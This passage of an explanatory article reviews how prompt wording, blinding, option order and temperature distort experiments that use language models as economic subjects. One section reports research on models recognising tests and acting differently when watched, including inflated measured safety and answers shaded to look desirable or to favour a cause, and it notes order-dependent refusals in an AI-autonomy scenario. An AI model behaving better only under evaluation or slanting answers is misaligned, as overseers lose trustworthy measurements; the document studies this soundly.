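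### Fixing the circumstances

One remedy is to state the missing circumstances in the prompt so the model doesn't have to infer them from the price. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 customer profiles per product, with details such as age, income and household size. The demand curve improved on average but still did not match the human one.

Fixing the price of a competing product created a new problem. When the prompt gave the rival of an $8.26 pack of Coca-Cola the same price, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price, and they care about other things too. Mentioning the rival's price in the prompt had made it the deciding factor. Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question draws attention to. An economist with human data can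 adjust for a rival's price after people have made their choices, but with a model the adjustment goes into the prompt and changes the choices.

A further test measured this trade-off against data from a panel of people who had repeated the pricing study. With 14 demographic facts about each customer, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut it to 0.097. The researchers then added measures such as risk aversion, financial literacy and personality, and the error rose back to about 0.2. Focalism may explain the increase, as they suggest. But they added the facts in only one order, so the increase may be due to particular facts, such as risk aversion, rather than the number of facts.

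To detect whether the circumstances have shifted, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Illusion of Intervention* that researchers ask about something the treatment could not change in a person. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health-coaching programs. If the first uses technical language, the model may start to write him as a serious athlete, while the second program's general advice may lead it to write him as someone less active, so the two ratings would come from two different men. A question about race can expose such a shift, because a conversation cannot change a person's race.

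They measured the shift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of simulated users giving each answer in the two conditions. If 60 percent gave one race in the first condition and 50 percent in the second, and everyone else gave the same other answer, the shift would be 0.1. In one experiment, users defined only by age and sex read a statement that favored one answer to a political survey question. In others, users discussed a book or a film with an assistant instructed to praise or criticize it. The simulated populations differed substantially between conditions for most models. Some of the questions were weaker tests than race, since a leading political statement might change which party a real person claims to support.

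Adding detail had mixed effects here too. In the survey, specifying region, income, education and marital status at first made the shift larger for several models. Adding answers to questions closely tied to the topic usually made it smaller, though GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved in the conversations. The estimated treatment effect also changed with the first few additions and then stabilized, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a stable estimate can still be wrong.

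The same check would be useful in studies of the model itself. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $10,000 may also change what the model infers about the recipient. A researcher could test for this by asking the model, in each version, how rich the recipient is.

### Stating the design

Gui and Toubia instead prefer to address the problem by telling the model about the experiment. Their unblinded prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomization. The model then has no reason to treat the price as a clue. The unblinded prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397, and the other OpenAI models they tested improved by 1 percent to more than 60 percent.

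The two prompts also assign the model different roles. It is a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert in predicting customers in the unblinded one, so some or all of the gain may come from the change of role. A cleaner test would use the expert role in both prompts and mention the randomization in only one.

Stating the design helped less after fine-tuning (further training, here on the human survey answers). A model with blinded prompts throughout had an error of 0.134 on kinds of product left out of that training, compared with 0.113 for a model with unblinded prompts throughout. The gap widened when the researchers mixed in irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, with the error rising to 0.233 for the blinded model and 0.120 for the unblinded one.

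Unblinding creates other problems. If the prompt gives the full range of prices, the model can compare $4 with the others, which a shopper who sees one price cannot do. Describing the experiment also makes it easier for the model to draw on published results. When the model itself is the subject of study, unblinding does not work at all, because the model then forecasts what customers will do instead of making its own choice.

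*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded prompts in the centipede game, where two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing. The first player can take 30 points and leave the other 10. If the first player passes, the second can take 60 and leave 20, and so on for up to six turns. If the last player passes, both get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other. A selfish player who expects the other to be equally selfish takes the 30 points at once.

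Across eight models, play depended more on the model than on the type of prompt. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn when the game could end in an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn on. Several smaller models took it at almost every opportunity.

This is weak evidence that blinding is unimportant. The blinded prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral experiment, so it did not hide the fact that there was an experiment. The unblinded prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice but did not mention the two versions of the game, so it did not test Gui and Toubia's remedy. Three of the eight models also passed a test of the rules less than 23 percent of the time, and a model that misreads the game may not respond sensibly to any prompt.

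The switch from choosing to predicting mattered more in a second task, which measures how much weight a chooser gives to another person's payoff. The chooser picks six divisions of points, and the score is the angle arctan((other − 50) / (self − 50)), where "other" and "self" are the average points given to each. Averages of 80 points each give 45 degrees, which counts as cooperative, while scores between about −12 and 22 degrees count as individualistic. GPT-5.4's score was individualistic when it made its own choices and cooperative when it predicted a participant's. Two studies that each used only one of these prompts would have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5.4.

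### How often models recognize a test

Hiding an experiment's design helps little if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) lists this recognition among the differences from human research, where participants usually don't know a study's precise purpose. Most of the evidence comes from AI safety research, where it is called evaluation awareness. Safety researchers worry that a model might behave well only during tests, which would make the tests worthless.

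*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and others found that models can recognize an evaluation from test vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusual formality. Economics prompts often contain test vocabulary and are unusually formal. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes recognition more to whether the task is plausible than to how realistic the scenario is. If this holds for economic games, a detailed backstory will not stop a model from recognizing a dictator game as a test while the request itself remains odd.

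Asking a model afterward whether it recognized a test does not show whether it recognized it while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Barrie and Törnberg's questionnaire about the naming game has the same weakness. Researchers can instead search the reasoning a model writes before its answer for mentions of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such mentions were extremely rare, but treats the count as a lower bound.

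Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of six open models separated test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, a random test prompt had more than a 70% chance of ranking above a random ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this signal follows a power law in model size across 15 models. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A classifier that flags an ultimatum game might therefore be detecting its numbered rules.

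### Whether recognition changes choices

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which written recognition of a test had little effect on what models did. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed, describes altering models internally to raise or lower their recognition of tests, with effects that varied from case to case. But Bharadwaj summarizes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that written recognition inflates measured safety. Anthropic also found that suppressing such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made harmful actions more likely.

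Part of the disagreement may arise because these studies treat all recognition of a test alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated cases where the model Qwen3-32B wrote that the user was testing its ability from cases where it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with the request more often in the ability cases, by 24 to 46 percentage points. The kind of test the model recognizes seems to matter more than whether it recognizes a test.

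None of this work used a standard economic game. No published study appears to have measured how often models recognize a dictator, ultimatum or public goods game as a test while they play, or how recognizing it changes their choices.

The nearest substitute is *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models' values distort their factual answers. The researchers asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the model that the user had a bet with a friend, and that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In half the runs, they reversed the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's answers would favor the good cause half the time. The researchers defined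 bias as 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the share of answers that favored the good cause. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90 percent of their answers favored the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16.

Some of this looks like a demand effect. In one published example, a Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause and that the prompt implied the user wanted a high number. In a variant where the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models favored the user, but with less bias than in the original version.

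Most models rarely showed clear recognition that they were being tested. Such recognition appeared in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces and in 2.6 percent of the summaries that users see, so studies that read only summaries will undercount it. Kimi and Qwen models mentioned a test much more often. When the researchers opened the prompt by saying it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior, the bias fell almost to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and turned negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

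Betley and colleagues infer that silent recognition of a test is unlikely to have caused the original bias, because telling the models they were being tested would then have changed nothing. That is reasonable, though a model might have recognized a test and guessed its purpose wrongly. The announcement made the models less helpful to the good cause, presumably because the prompt demanded accuracy and a test of accuracy rewards honest estimates. In a dictator game, where the obvious thing to test is generosity, the same announcement could well increase giving.

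### Why a recognized test of fairness gives biased results

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Language models show it on personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied how many questions a model received, on the theory that more questions make the purpose clearer. GPT-4's answers shifted toward the desirable end by 1.20 human standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. The models in that study are old, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) still found large effects in nine models.

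Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, so a model that recognizes a sharing game as a test of fairness can split the money evenly even if it would divide the same sum differently during another task. The even split then shows only that the model can identify which answer looks fair.

This distortion raises the average gift and also shrinks the differences between conditions. Suppose a model gives half whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise gives 20 percent to a stranger and 30 percent to a friend. If it recognizes the test 80 percent of the time, it gives strangers 44 percent and friends 46 percent on average, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 2. Lin describes the same compression in questionnaires, where answers cluster near the top of the scale and separate traits merge into one.

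Recognition can also create a difference between two versions of a game that would otherwise produce the same result. If the same model recognizes a plainly worded dictator game 80 percent of the time but a business version only 20 percent of the time, it gives strangers 44 percent on average in the first and 26 percent in the second. A researcher might conclude that business wording makes the model selfish, though the model would give the same amount in both versions if it never recognized a test.

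Okada and colleagues reduced models' bias toward desirable-sounding answers by making them choose between statements that sounded equally desirable, and the answers still largely matched the personalities the models had been assigned. An economic experiment could similarly offer a choice between an equal split and a larger combined payoff, so that both options look respectable. Experimenters can also hint in some runs that the study is about generosity and in others that it is about bargaining skill. If the model gives the same amount either way, a guess about the study's purpose is unlikely to explain its giving.

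## How much does the wording change the answer?

The wording of a prompt can change a model's answer even when the prompt doesn't hint at the study's purpose. Someone who prefers a safe investment to a risky one should choose it whether it is listed first or second, whether it is labeled A or B, and whether the question says "choose" or "select," because these details don't affect the payoffs. If a model's choice changes with them, the experiment has partly measured the model's sensitivity to the prompt.

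Other changes alter the decision itself, so a chooser with stable preferences could reasonably choose differently. For example, it makes sense to take fewer risks with a client's savings than with points in a game. Some changes are harder to classify. Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss doesn't change the payoff, but people respond to the description. A model that also responds to it may be a better surrogate for people and a worse decision maker. Asking for reasons before the answer is also hard to classify, because the answer then builds on those reasons.

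### Free answers, fixed options and explanations

Experimenters have not agreed on a format for the model's answers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments. Two let the model answer freely, one offered multiple choice, and nine used both.

To find out whether the answer format matters, researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model played the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game, a public goods game and the bomb risk game, where a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and loses everything if an opened box contains a bomb. The models could name any amount in one condition and picked from 21 evenly spaced options in the other.

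Wang and colleagues summarized the results in a sensitivity score, the share of comparisons that showed a statistically significant change. Switching to multiple choice changed the answers significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons (four models in five roles), for a score of 55 percent. Assigning the model a persona produced a score of 35.7 percent.

The sensitivity score counts changes without regard to their size, which matters in the paper's other experiment. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. Chance decided which account paid out in the risk version, while one account belonged to another player in the social version.

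A model's choices can contradict each other. It might pick X when it could have afforded Y, and in another round pick Y when it could have bought X with money left over. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious these contradictions are. It equals 1 if some utility function could explain all the choices. A score of 0.9 means that the contradictions disappear only if every budget shrinks by 10 percent. The researchers sent the 25 tasks either one at a time, keeping the earlier conversation in view, or all in one prompt. They also tried a multiple-choice version, sent one task at a time.

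| Model | Risk, one at a time | Risk, one prompt | Risk, multiple choice | Social, one at a time | Social, one prompt | Social, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

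Putting all the tasks in one prompt lowered Qwen's consistency score from 0.980 to 0.739. Groups of people average between 0.881 and 0.980 on comparable risk tasks, so Qwen went from matching the most consistent groups to being far less consistent than any of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. The sensitivity score for this format change was still 75 percent, or six of eight comparisons, because DeepSeek's rise from 0.999 to 1.000 counted as much as Qwen's fall.

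Wang and colleagues recommend open-ended answers wherever the task allows them. They note that a list of options may resemble questions in a model's training data or hint at the experiment's purpose. If so, some apparent format effects are contamination or demand effects.

Asking for an explanation can also change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an affordable-housing experiment in which models chose without explaining, chose and then explained, or explained and then chose. Across 360 matched choices, explaining first changed 35.3 percent of the answers from Gemma 3 12B and 29.7 percent of those from Phi-4 14B.

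These percentages are similar, but the two models have different problems. All of Gemma's changes went in the same direction, so the format would bias its average answer. Phi-4's changes were split almost evenly between the two directions, so its average barely moved. When the explanation came after the choice, and so could not have influenced it, Phi-4 still changed 20.6 percent of its answers, compared with 1.4 percent for Gemma. Much of Phi-4's instability must therefore come from something other than the content of its explanations, such as the request to explain or random variation between runs.

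### First place and the letter A

If the first option is always called A, a preference for A could be due to the letter or the position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the two by testing all combinations of order, label, framing and a request for justification. In five large experiments, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar items were. Order and labels affected the answers of all three models, and the framing and the request for justification changed the size of these biases.

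Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce either bias. In Gui and Toubia's study, a similar statement about prices did reduce the errors, presumably because the model had been treating the price as a clue. The difference suggests that the models here were not treating first place as a clue to the right answer, and that the bias is more like a habit.

Similarity judgments involve no payoffs, so they don't show how much order matters in an economic choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models on investment decisions. They gave the models each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary, and asked for a single letter. The models answered without reasoning first.

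Economists who infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, need the choices to meet certain conditions. Buchanan and Foster turned six of these conditions into scores from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the more probable choice | 1.000 for all |
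| Transitivity | A model that favors X over Y and Y over Z also favors X over Z | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally probable choices | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

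The reflexivity score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each letter. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score, 0.836, which means it split its choices about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it chose the same letter more than 99 percent of the time.

The independence score is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), when the inferior portfolio is added to the menu. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a shift in the odds of about 17 percent. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, a 15-fold shift, such as from even odds to 15 to 1.

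### Why order matters most near indifference

A model can rank different portfolios consistently and still favor one of two identical portfolios, because the log odds of its choice combine a preference between the portfolios with a bonus for position. Suppose the bonus for first place is 1. If the model prefers portfolio X to Y by 4, the log odds of choosing X are 5 when X comes first and 3 when it comes second, so the model favors X in either order. If it prefers X by only 0.5, the log odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so it favors whichever portfolio comes first.

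| Strength of preference for X | Chance of choosing X when first | Chance of choosing X when second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |

Changing the order of the options shifts the log odds of the model's choice, so a weak preference appears to reverse while a strong one keeps its direction. Adding an irrelevant third option can have the same effect for the same reason.

Buchanan and Foster found that position affected the choices of seven open models more when neither portfolio was clearly better. They presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14.0 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42.0 percent where the model's estimated utility for the two portfolios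 was equal.

Ordinary tests of good sense will therefore miss order effects, since models pass them in any order. Measurements of risk attitude are much more vulnerable, because a certainty equivalent is a point of indifference and order most affects the choices that determine it.

The remedy is to ask every question in both orders. In the example with the weak preference, the log odds of A over B are 1.5 when X is A and 0.5 when Y is A. Half the difference is 0.5, which is the true strength of preference because the position bonus cancels out. Subtracting the same correction from every question would be less reliable, because the bonus depends on the options. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option by about 0.3 in one set of menus and the second by about 1.0 in others drawn at random.

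Asking a model to reason before choosing does not reliably remove position bias. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves first, the bias grew in all four, and Qwen's switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Llama-3.1-8B's bonus for the option listed first rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Part of that increase occurred because its choices also became more sensitive to returns. After adjusting for that sensitivity, being listed first was still worth about 14 percentage points of expected return, up from about 4.5.

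### Paraphrases and system prompts

Buchanan and Foster also measured how risk-averse each model was, using the formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where V is the value of a portfolio, μ its expected return in percent and σ its standard deviation. A larger β means stronger risk aversion. With the original wording, β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011 across the 12 models.

They then repeated the experiment with the seven open models in two other wordings, a terse list and a version that replaced phrases with near-synonyms, such as "select" for "choose." Ministral 3 8B was the most risk-averse model in the original wording, with a β of 0.0114. Its β was 0.0043 in both of the other wordings.

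The difference between a β of 0.0114 and a β of 0.0043 is enough to reverse a choice. For example, one portfolio might have a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. At a β of 0.0114, the safer portfolio is worth 3.6 and the riskier one −1.4. At 0.0043, they are worth 4.5 and 5.7, so the riskier one has the higher value.

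The wording also changed how the models ranked on risk aversion. Gemma 4 31B, whose β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, was much less risk-averse than Ministral in the original wording and slightly more risk-averse in the other two. The finding that the models are risk-averse held up better, since β was positive for every model in every wording, though close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B in the terse version.

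The researchers tested the estimation method by training Llama-3.1-8B to choose as if its β were 0.0045. They then estimated β at 0.00456 from menus that were not in the training data. The training also nearly eliminated the position bias. The large shifts between wordings are therefore more likely to reflect the models' behavior than a fault in the method.

In the dictator games of Einwiller and colleagues, subtle changes in phrasing greatly changed the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash kept, while the DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an even split.

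The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's product made several models much more generous, including DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt from xAI's Grok had a similar effect on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, but Claude's had little effect on any model.

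A model tested without a system prompt may show a different level of generosity than it does in a commercial product, which adds its own system prompt. Averaging over many wordings of the game does not solve this problem if every run has the same system prompt.

### Recent models that hardly move

Most of the models above are small or old, and newer ones can behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found two groups. Conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options, to whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and to requests for an explanation, while reasoning models were not. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor in this difference.

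The most thorough test of current models is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities. The researchers gave models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each offer 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model is equally likely to choose either option. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens and refuses it for 10 has an estimate of about 9.5.

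The researchers varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 structural variants, which changed the layout or tone, such as by presenting the game as a table or computer code, or in the voice of a drill sergeant, a lawyer or a crime novel. A further set of 31 semantic variants included the original prompt and versions with an added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

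The table shows how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The last row gives the standard deviation over repetitions of the same prompt, and each of the other rows gives the largest difference between versions.

| What varied | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers shown together or separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Order of the options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
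| Added sentence (semantic variants) | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
| Layout or tone (structural variants) | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Answer format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.312 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they write that it is substantially more stable than the others. The figures are spreads, so larger numbers mean less stability. Opus 5's largest shift is about 15 percent of the gamble's average value.

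The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of stability than they look. The figures for the structural and semantic variants exclude the 20 percent of versions that varied most. The test also could not detect small changes. For example, a model whose true certainty equivalent moved from 9.2 to 9.8 would make the same choices throughout.

Some of the variants also change more than the wording. One added sentence states that the tokens convert to computing credits for the model, and another states that a charity will receive a donation proportional to the tokens. Two of the structural variants tell the model to maximize its tokens. A model with stable preferences could respond to any of these changes, so part of Opus 5's movement may be reasonable. But stable preferences do not explain its shift of almost one token when only the order of the options changed.

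The order of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so often. In one scenario, an AI system chose between a fixed amount of autonomy and a gamble that could give it more or less. Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the fixed amount came first. Discarding those refusals would leave a sample drawn mostly from trials that listed the fixed amount first.

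### A preference or a calculation?

OpenAI's models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same period. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. The expected value is the same (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10) whether a lawyer or a drill sergeant presents the gamble.

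Evidence from older models supports this explanation. They were closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the offers together or had room to reason, both of which make the calculation easier. But calculation was only part of the problem. In realistic scenarios about subjects such as medicine and farming, most older models gave the correct expected value even when they chose against it, because details of the story outweighed it.

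Newer models more often ignore the scenario. Among OpenAI models' replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. These figures come from written explanations, which may not reveal what caused the choice.

Models can also give stable answers when they follow a rule other than expected value. In some scenarios, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models avoided the gamble in these scenarios even when it had the higher expected value, and rewording moved their answers by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 is the full range of payoffs. When a bad outcome meant only a smaller quantity of something, such as revenue or trips, rewording moved their answers by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude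 that answers are stable when the scenario points to a single rule, whichever rule that is.

The same caution applies to high consistency scores. In the budget tasks, a model that puts every point into the account with the better exchange rate gets a perfect CCEI, as does a model that carefully weighs risk against return.

An economist could reply that how a model arrives at its answers makes no difference. In the revealed-preference tradition, preferring something means choosing it consistently, and people also follow rules of thumb. This is right for predicting answers to further questions of the same kind, because a model that always maximizes expected tokens in such games is disposed to do so, whatever its method.

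A model that applies a formula to the numbers in the prompt may behave differently when there are no numbers, or when a second million dollars is worth much less to someone than the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in the token game were almost perfectly stable under rewording, but this stability did not predict how it would choose when the payoffs were much larger. When they reached millions of dollars, it became more cautious than the formula implies.

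Sharing games are harder to reduce to a calculation because no formula determines how much to give a stranger, but a model can still answer every version by splitting the money in half. To test whether such a model cares about the other player's welfare or only applies a rule, an experimenter could make an equal split a poor way to help, for instance by doubling every dollar the recipient gets.

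## What does temperature do, and how many subjects are a thousand answers?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because a program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. An experimenter who sends one prompt a thousand times gets a spread of answers that looks like data from a thousand people. The spread depends partly on the temperature setting, and the conclusions it can support depend on what differed between one answer and the next.

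### A preference plus noise

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The temperature, τ, determines how these scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A high temperature narrows the gaps between scores, while a low temperature widens them, so the top token gets nearly all the probability.

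If two options share all the probability, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ)), where gap is the difference between their scores and τ is the temperature. With a gap of 2, the model picks that option 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 percent at 1 and 73 percent at 2.

Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically identical to the random utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to analyze human choices. In that model, the chooser adds a new random shock to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. For a one-token choice, the total is u_i + τε_i, where u_i is the option's value, τ is the temperature, which scales the shocks, and ε_i is drawn from a bell-like, slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. Economists studying people have to infer the values from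 choices and assume a distribution for the shocks, but with an open model they can read the values directly, and they know the distribution because the sampling program generates the shocks.

When a model chooses between two single tokens, temperature never changes which one it favors. At temperature zero, the model always picks the option with the higher score, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. Some experimenters use zero to remove noise, but this also removes all evidence of how strong the preference is. At other temperatures, the share of answers going to each option is evidence of that strength, but readers need to know the temperature to interpret it. The same gap in scores produces an 88 percent share for the favored option at temperature 1 and a 73 percent share at temperature 2.

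Very high temperatures also make tokens that aren't answers more likely. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) raised the temperature of Gemma 4 31B from 1 to 2 in a simple game, and the share of invalid replies went from zero to 13 percent.

### When the model reasons first

The formula describes a single draw, but a model that reasons before it answers may draw thousands of tokens, and temperature affects every one. By the time the model states its choice, its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the last draw adds little randomness. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over every possible line of reasoning, each weighted by its own probability, and no single gap in scores determines it.

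Suppose a model can follow any of three lines of reasoning in a dictator game. One has a score of 1 and leads it to keep the money. The other two have scores of 0 and lead it to share. If the model picks among them in a single draw, it keeps the money in 79 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.5, 58 percent at 1 and 45 percent at 2. Sharing becomes the more common choice at 2 because a higher temperature makes the three lines more equally likely, and two of them lead to sharing. So when a reasoning model's choices change with temperature, the change may be more than extra noise around a fixed preference.

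Experimenters often cannot run this comparison on current commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set temperature only if they turn reasoning off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature because some values return an error. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the previous version requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset.

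Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may make the model loop or reason less well. Google has since deprecated the setting, and it has no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who sets that model's temperature to zero still gets an ordinary reply, and may then report a setting that never applied. Researchers can still choose any temperature for models they run on their own hardware.

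### Why an average can stay put

Of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, five set the temperature to 1, three to 0 and one to 0.7. Two tried several values and found no significant differences. In their own budget tasks, Wang and colleagues also found that temperatures between 0 and 1 did not affect the consistency score (CCEI) of any of their four models. They recommend using the developer's default.

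Using default temperatures is sensible if the aim is to learn how a model behaves for ordinary users, but GPT-4o's default was 1 and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.3. With a score gap of 2 between two options, GPT-4o would pick the favored one 88 percent of the time and DeepSeek 99.9 percent. Any difference in how much the two models' answers vary therefore partly reflects their settings. Using the same temperature for both would not fully solve this, because a gap of 2 may not mean the same strength of preference in each model.

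The finding of no effect also doesn't rule out changes that averages miss. If a model always gives $50 at a low temperature and gives $40, $50 or $60 equally often at a higher one, its average gift is $50 in both cases. The CCEI can miss a change in attitude to risk because it measures only consistency within one run of 25 choices, and a bold run and a cautious one can both score 1. If a higher temperature made cautious runs much more common, the model's average attitude to risk would change but its average CCEI would not.

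Foster's data contain a real example from matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, earns more when the two players' choices match, and the other, Column, earns more when they differ. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Top matches Left, and Bottom matches Right. With a base prize of $100, Column earns $200 for a mismatch and $100 for a match. Row earns $100 for a mismatch, $200 for Bottom and Right, and $100 times k for Top and Left, where k is 2, 4 or 8.

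The table shows the choices Qwen3.8 27B made when it answered without reasoning. The middle column gives the share of replies that went to a prompt's less common choice, averaged across prompts. The last column gives the number of prompts, out of 216, for which at least 95 percent of replies were the same.

| Temperature | Share choosing Left as Column, k = 8 | Less common choice, average over prompts | Prompts with nearly uniform replies |
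|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.2% | 9.3% | 122 |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 17.7% | 49 |
| 0.75 | 54.2% | 23.6% | 20 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 28.9% | 7 |
| 1.25 | 54.2% | 31.4% | 2 |

Raising the temperature changed the overall share choosing Left by less than 5 percentage points, but replies to the same prompt went from mostly uniform to thoroughly mixed. At the low temperature, some prompts nearly always produced Left and others nearly always Right, which the average over prompts did not show.

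### Can a model choose at random on purpose?

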